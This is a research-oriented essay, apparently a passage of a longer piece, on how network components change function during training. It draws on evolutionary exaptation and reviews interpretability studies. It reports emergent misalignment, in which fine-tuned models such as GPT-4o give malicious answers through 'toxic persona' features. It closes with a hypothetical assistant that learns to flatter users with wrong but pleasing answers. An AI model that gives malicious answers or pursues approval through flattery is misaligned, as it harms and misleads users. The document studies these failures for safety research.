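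Pope's criticism is strong against using evolution to predict how far an AI's goals will stray from what its developers intended. It has less force against the hypothesis about components, because selection acts on the genes that govern how feathers grow, without a lifetime of learning in between. In this comparison the genome corresponds to the weights and the feather to a component. The hypothesis is also compatible with Pope's argument that training almost never gives a network the goal of maximising its training score, and that language models predict text without wanting to. If the score does not become the goal, something else must determine the goal, and existing components are a candidate.

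Even with fine control over the weights, gradient descent can only favour differences that affect the loss. If moving right and seeking the coin always lead to the same moves in training, the loss is the same for both. More varied training, such as moving the coin, can separate the two goals. Barnett and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger when the training data distinguish the goals that matter.

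### One network instead of a population

Evolution works on populations of variants, some of which leave more offspring, whereas gradient descent usually works on one network and calculates how to change it. This difference weakens the analogy, although components within a network can still compete to do the same job. Gradient descent also relaxes the requirement that each stage be useful, because each step normally uses a small sample of the training data. A step can therefore make the network worse overall, and training will still continue.

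A network's history is easier to trace than that of feathers, because an earlier checkpoint is the direct ancestor of a later one, while *Sinosauropteryx* is only a cousin of the birds. A single training run has no cousins to compare, but researchers can produce them by training again from different random weights or by continuing one checkpoint in two ways.

### All the weights at once

Evolution and gradient descent have a similar mathematical form. Quantitative geneticists describe how a population responds to selection with an equation, due to Russell Lande, that resembles the rule for updating weights:

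change in average traits = genetic variation × direction in which fitness rises fastest

change in weights = learning rate × direction in which loss falls fastest

But evolution can use only the variation that a population happens to have, while gradient descent can adjust billions of weights in one step. Two parts of a network that need each other can therefore develop at the same time, as *a* and *b* did in the small example, without either first serving another function. So a complex component is weaker evidence of a change of function in a network than in an animal.

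Changes of function are also harder to trace in a network than in feathers. Palaeontologists can recognise a vane by its shaft and barbs, and all living birds share many of the genes that build feathers. A neuron keeps its position in the network throughout training, but everything it responds to may change, and its earlier function may move to other neurons. To claim that one component became another, researchers have to show continuity in what it computes, using checkpoints close enough together to catch the change.

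Training can produce by-products too. Each weight affects the network's response to many inputs, so a change that improves its response to some inputs also alters its response to others. Similarly, selection for one biological trait can change others linked to it.

### Training scores that change on known dates

Researchers are still trying to discover what pressures shaped early feathers, whereas engineers choose the pressures that shape a network. They usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next piece of text, in fine-tuning it learns to imitate examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning it receives a reward for the results of what it does. A component that exists at the end of pretraining cannot have formed because of the later rewards, so at least part of its history is clear even if it then becomes essential to pursuing a rewarded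 outcome.

Knowing how a network was scored during training makes the history of its components' functions easier to recover, but is not enough to establish it. "Predicting text" covers grammar, arithmetic and the plots of novels, much as "display" covers courtship and threats. A component could move from one of these jobs to another while the scoring method stayed the same, just as feathers changed their use while selection went on favouring animals that left more young. Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the network's actions partly determine which situations it learns from, much as animals affect their own evolution when they move to a new habitat or change their diet.

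### A record that researchers can rerun

Palaeontologists cannot watch an extinct animal use its feathers, but researchers can run a checkpoint, which is a complete working copy of a network saved during training. They can give it the same inputs as the finished network, disable a component and measure what that component contributed at the time. They can also calculate which training examples would have strengthened the component, which comes close to measuring the past selection that Amundson and Lauder thought nearly impossible to identify.

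Saphra recommends running any analysis on several checkpoints, and points to families of language models, such as Pythia, whose developers have released them. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post describes another set, with 600 checkpoints from each of several runs of two small models. But a network with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 600 checkpoints would need 84 terabytes and would still miss most of the training steps. Disabling a component can also put a network in a state it never encountered in training, and Saphra warns that the resulting errors may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

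Researchers can also remove the suspected precursor from a checkpoint, resume training, and see whether the goal still forms, forms later or comes out different. If it forms as before, the precursor was not necessary. The precursor may still have contributed in the original run, because the network may have developed the goal in a different way without it.

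## Experiments that trace network components whose role changed in training

Several research groups have compared the same parts of a network at different points in training. Most studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and most looked at skills such as copying a pattern. A component may get better at its existing role, take on an additional one, or replace its old role with a new one. Only the last two are changes of function.

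### Testing the same attention heads throughout training

A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, its activations, which pass from layer to layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations, such as whether a noun is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Ablation shows whether the network depends on a component. When researchers run these tests on a series of checkpoints, a change of role appears as one effect fading while another grows.

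Attention heads suit this method because each keeps its place in the network throughout training. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, an attention head picks out other tokens, usually earlier ones, and passes on information from them.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied heads that might support in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. They scored every head for two jobs:

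- An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. To measure this, they showed the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice and recorded how much attention the head paid to the right token during the repeat.
- A function-vector head produces a compact code for the task that the examples illustrate. To measure this, they gave the model ten examples with shuffled answers and replaced the head's output with its average output on correct examples. The score was the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

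They applied these scores to 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. The heads that scored highest for one job rarely did for the other, and in seven models the two groups did not overlap. Ablating function-vector heads clearly damaged in-context learning, especially in larger models. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads did no more harm than ablating random heads, as long as the top-scoring function-vector heads were kept.

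Many of the function-vector heads started as induction heads. Their induction scores were high early in training and fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the heads changed roles. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the harder function-vector role easier to learn. The order alone does not establish that, since a head's position in the network might suit it to both roles. Researchers could test the idea by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

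*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes an earlier case in which internal structure came before an ability. In models trained to fill in hidden words, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, and the models then acquired grammatical abilities in a second abrupt step. The heads dealt with grammar from the start, so this looks more like a structure becoming useful for more tasks of the same kind than a change of role.

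### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, located a change of role by moving weights from one checkpoint to another. They trained a small transformer, with two layers of eight attention heads each, to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two labeled characters followed by a third of the same type as one of them, and the network had to give the third character's label.

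The labels of the 12,800 character types stayed the same throughout training, so the network could either read the label next to the matching example or recall the label from training and find it among the two in the input. To see which strategy dominated, the team swapped the two labels in the input. The network would then give the swapped label if it was reading and the original label if it was recalling.

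The reading strategy emerged first. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then recall took over. Second-layer heads copied a label from the input to the answer under both strategies, but first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current token.

Two weight-swapping experiments support this account. In the first, the team put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. Checkpoints from after the first flat stretch of training behaved almost as before, even those from the stage when reading dominated. In the second, the team kept the first layer as it was at one checkpoint and gave the second layer its later weights, and the network's behaviour hardly changed from that point. The switch from reading to recall therefore took place in the first layer.

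The first-layer heads changed role, while the second-layer heads kept copying labels, at first mainly for one strategy and later for another. We could call the second-layer heads unchanged or co-opted, depending on whether we describe their role as "copying a label" or "reading the answer from the examples". The same question arises with a feather's vane that pushes against air, first for balance and later for flight.

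Singh and colleagues then trained new networks on data that only reading could solve. A network stalled for a long time on its own, but it learned quickly when the team gave it the second layer of the finished recall network and kept that layer fixed. The finished layer might have retained something from its earlier period of reading, so they also tested second layers from a network trained only on data that recall could solve. Only the layers saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training allowed a new network to learn reading.

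Reading and recall developed together and shared a layer, and the slower strategy helped the faster one to appear, so reading was not simply a precursor of recall. The result also depends on the data, because recall never replaced reading when the matching example was the same image as the character in question. The team repeated this last result in a 12-layer transformer, but traced the shared parts only in the small network, which had learned an artificial skill.

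### One dictionary for many checkpoints

One head can do several jobs, so researchers also follow smaller units called features. A feature is a direction in the activations, or a fixed pattern across many numbers, whose strength shows how strongly a concept is present in the input. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of these directions and approximately rebuilds any activation by adding up a few of them.

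Researchers can fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, but then they have to match the entries in one to those in the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested this approach on Pythia-160M, a small language model. It fitted the dictionaries to the weights of the unembedding instead of to activations. The unembedding is the last step of the network and turns activations into predictions of the next token. Each of the 32 dictionaries could rebuild the unembedding weights at its own checkpoint, but they needed many more active features than a dictionary shared across checkpoints did, and their entries had no common numbering. A dictionary fitted only to the final checkpoint failed on the early ones. If the same happens with activations, a feature can seem to be missing early in training only because the dictionary doesn't fit.

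Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a single dictionary fitted to many checkpoints together. For each input, it calculates one strength for each feature from the activations of all the checkpoints. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations separately:

activation at checkpoint *c* ≈ constant for *c* + sum over all features of (strength of the feature × direction of the feature at *c*)

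The features' strengths are shared across checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own directions for them. A penalty during fitting shrinks a feature's direction towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so the direction's length shows when the feature forms and fades. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

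This design limits what a crosscoder can find. Because the strengths are the same for all checkpoints, each feature in the dictionary responds to the same inputs throughout training. If a group of neurons stopped responding to praise and began responding to insults, the crosscoder would probably show one feature shrinking and another growing. It is better suited to finding features that respond to the same inputs but gain new effects.

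Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. In an early stage that lasted until about step 1,000 of 143,000, the models learned simple word statistics. Most features began to form around that step, and most of them persisted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that detect repeated patterns mostly appeared after step 10,000.

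To connect features to a skill, the team tested whether the small model matched verbs to subjects in phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. Three of the phrase features took turns as the most important one, so components replaced each other rather than one component changing role. Ge and colleagues also found that most features' directions changed almost completely around step 1,000, but this doesn't show that the features changed role either, because the later layers may have changed to match.

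*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares two or three checkpoints at a time and reports that features move from detecting particular word endings, such as "-ists", to detecting grammatical groups. Some features are shared between checkpoints and others are specific to one, so a late, general feature may have replaced an early detector instead of developing from it.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, fitted separate dictionaries to seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features by the inputs that activated them. They found about 50 features in each model that persisted through most of training. In Pythia-160M, 73% of these were present by step 1,000. Ablating all the persistent features together raised the loss by 0.90, so the typical probability the model gave to the right next token fell by a factor of about 2.5.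 Ablating a similar number of comparably positioned features that had not persisted raised the loss by 0.57. The margins of error overlap in this model, but the difference was clear in Pythia-410M (0.52 against 0.14).

About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active before training began, when the weights were still random. Like the open skull joints that Gould and Vrba discussed, these features existed before they had any use. The inputs that the features responded to were largely fixed by step 1,000, but the features' directions kept changing. Restoring the step-1,000 directions in the finished network raised the loss about as much as ablating the features. The features' effects may have changed, but the old directions may also have failed just because the layers that read them had changed. The safest conclusion is that the features kept responding to the same inputs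 and the network came to depend more on those features.

Another weakness of dictionaries is that two fitted to the same network from different random starting points often contain different individual features (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). The same study found that small groups of directions recur more reliably, and that the features that do recur carry most of the useful signal. A claim about one feature's history is therefore safer if it also holds for the group around it.

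### What fine-tuning does to existing parts

A simpler test compares a network at only two checkpoints, before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applied this test to entity tracking, the ability to keep track of the things a text mentions. Models fine-tuned on mathematics were much better at entity tracking than the original model, but mainly the same group of components performed it in all of them. These components kept their role and improved at it, mostly by better handling information about the position of the correct item.

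Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found something closer to co-option. They compared the language model Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, which sometimes backtracks, meaning that it abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. They found a direction in the original model's activations and added it to each model's activations, a method called steering. This caused backtracking only in the fine-tuned model.

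The direction therefore existed before it affected backtracking, and fine-tuning must have changed how the rest of the network responds to it. To know whether it gained a role or switched roles, we would need to know whether it still does its earlier job in the fine-tuned model. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several directions that together produce backtracking.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, using 6,000 questions per subject, then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts.

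The team fitted a dictionary of 2.1 million features to GPT-4o's activations on text like its pretraining data. It picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. One of the ten responded mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, a level at which the test prompts revealed no misbehaviour.

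Steering with the feature already worked in GPT-4o before the harmful fine-tuning, whereas the backtracking direction had no such effect in the original Llama. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning strengthened the persona feature's existing role than that it created a new one. The feature may have changed role earlier, when OpenAI turned a network that predicts text into an assistant. A feature that had helped to predict what villains say in stories would then have begun to shape the model's own answers. Testing this would require steering checkpoints from before and during that process. Wang and colleagues started from the finished assistant, and they propose the origin in text prediction as a plausible explanation.

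*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence about where such features originate. In four models with public weights, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team traced these features to a million web documents from a pretraining collection and found recurring stories of villains and domination. To show that the features depend on such stories, researchers would have to train a model without the stories.

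### Fine-tuning with the precursor suppressed

To find out whether a behaviour needed a feature in order to form, researchers can repeat the training with the feature suppressed. If **u** is a direction of length 1, they change every activation **x** as follows:

new **x** = **x** − (**x** · **u**) **u**

The intervention removes the part of the activation along the direction **u** and leaves the rest unchanged. The experiment needs a control run that removes a random direction, since any interference with training might weaken the behaviour.

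In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an assistant model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice, with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless in one pass and cautious in the other. The differences between the activations gave a small set of directions that were similar across medicine, finance, sport and code.

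He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. Without suppression, 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Suppressing the persona directions throughout reduced this to zero, while suppressing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the model without harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Suppressing them only after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misbehaviour, so the directions mattered more for forming the behaviour than for sustaining it.

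The suppressed model also failed to learn the bad advice. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed its ability to represent a bad character at all, rather than the route from narrow to broad misbehaviour. The result also depends on how the precursor is suppressed. When he only blocked weight updates along the persona directions, the misaligned rate stayed at 26.6%, so a failed suppression is weak evidence that a precursor was unnecessary.

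All these results come from one model. Nadaf extracted the directions from a finished assistant, so they could have formed during pretraining or later. As in GPT-4o, the directions could already cause misbehaviour before the harmful fine-tuning, which again suggests that fine-tuning strengthened their role rather than changed it.

Nadaf's work also shows why such studies need harmless fine-tuning for comparison. He measured how far training shifted the model towards misaligned answers, and a harmless mixture of data moved this measure almost as far as a harmful one (115 against 128). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes, as a next step, tracking measures of personas throughout harmful fine-tuning and comparing them with matched harmless runs.

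None of these studies shows a learned goal changing roles. In-context learning, backtracking and entity tracking are skills. A toxic persona is closer to a trait, since it makes certain kinds of answer more likely across many subjects. To show that a network has a goal, researchers would have to find that it changes its actions as needed to reach the same outcome.

### A hypothetical case: the pursuit of approval

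Suppose engineers train an assistant by reinforcement learning, with users' ratings as the reward, and it starts telling users what they want to hear. During pretraining, one of its features became active when praise was about to appear in a text and made words such as "brilliant" more likely. Researchers suspect that reinforcement learning connected this feature to the choice of answers, so that the assistant now prefers answers it predicts will earn praise.

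Researchers first have to check that the assistant has approval as a goal. They write test conversations in which each user hints at a liking for either compliments or blunt criticism, and the pleasing answer is always wrong. An assistant with a habit of flattery would flatter everyone, while one that pursued approval would be harsh to users who like blunt criticism. The assistant might give the pleasing answer in 10% of conversations before reinforcement learning, 35% halfway through and 60% at the end.

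The researchers then compare three explanations for the pursuit of approval. If the praise feature was co-opted, it drives the pursuit. If the mechanism was built anew, an approval detector that formed during reinforcement learning drives the pursuit. If the praise feature is merely correlated, another old component drives the pursuit, and the feature becomes more active only because pleasing answers tend to bring thanks. The table gives invented results for each explanation.

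| Test | Praise feature co-opted | New detector built | Praise feature merely correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the praise feature before reinforcement learning | Worse at predicting praise; still 10% | Worse at predicting praise; still 10% | Worse at predicting praise; still 10% |
| Ablate it halfway through | Falls from 35% to 20% | Still 35% | Still 35% |
| Ablate it at the end | Falls from 60% to 15% | Still 60% | Still 60% |
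| Ablate any approval detector that first appears during reinforcement learning | None found | Falls from 60% to 15% | None found, or still 60% |
| Repeat reinforcement learning with the praise feature suppressed | Reaches 15% | Reaches 60% | Reaches 60% |

The first test establishes the feature's old role but can't distinguish between the three explanations. Neither can a probe, since it could find the feature at every checkpoint under all of them. If the feature's role changed, its effect on the choice of answers must have grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning.

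Amplifying the feature in the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would show whether its role was new. If the feature was co-opted, the network should produce more words of praise but guess no better what each user wants to hear. If the feature already made the network choose pleasing answers, reinforcement learning strengthened an existing role, as harmful fine-tuning seems to have done with the persona features. The researchers would also ablate the feature at the end of training and measure how well the network predicts praise in ordinary text. If the predictions get worse, the feature has kept its old role and gained a new one. If they don't, the new role has probably replaced the old one.

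Real results would probably be less tidy. Ablating the praise feature at the end might cut the rate to 15% while the repeated training still reached 60%, which would mean the original network co-opted the feature but didn't need it. Suppressing the feature might also make the network worse at understanding users in general, so the researchers would need to check its answers in conversations that don't involve anyone's approval.

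The praise feature might also have helped a new detector to form. To test this, the researchers could suppress the feature during only the first part of reinforcement learning and see when the detector appears. If it appears much later than when they suppress a random feature, the praise feature probably helped to build it, even though ablating that feature in the finished network changes nothing.
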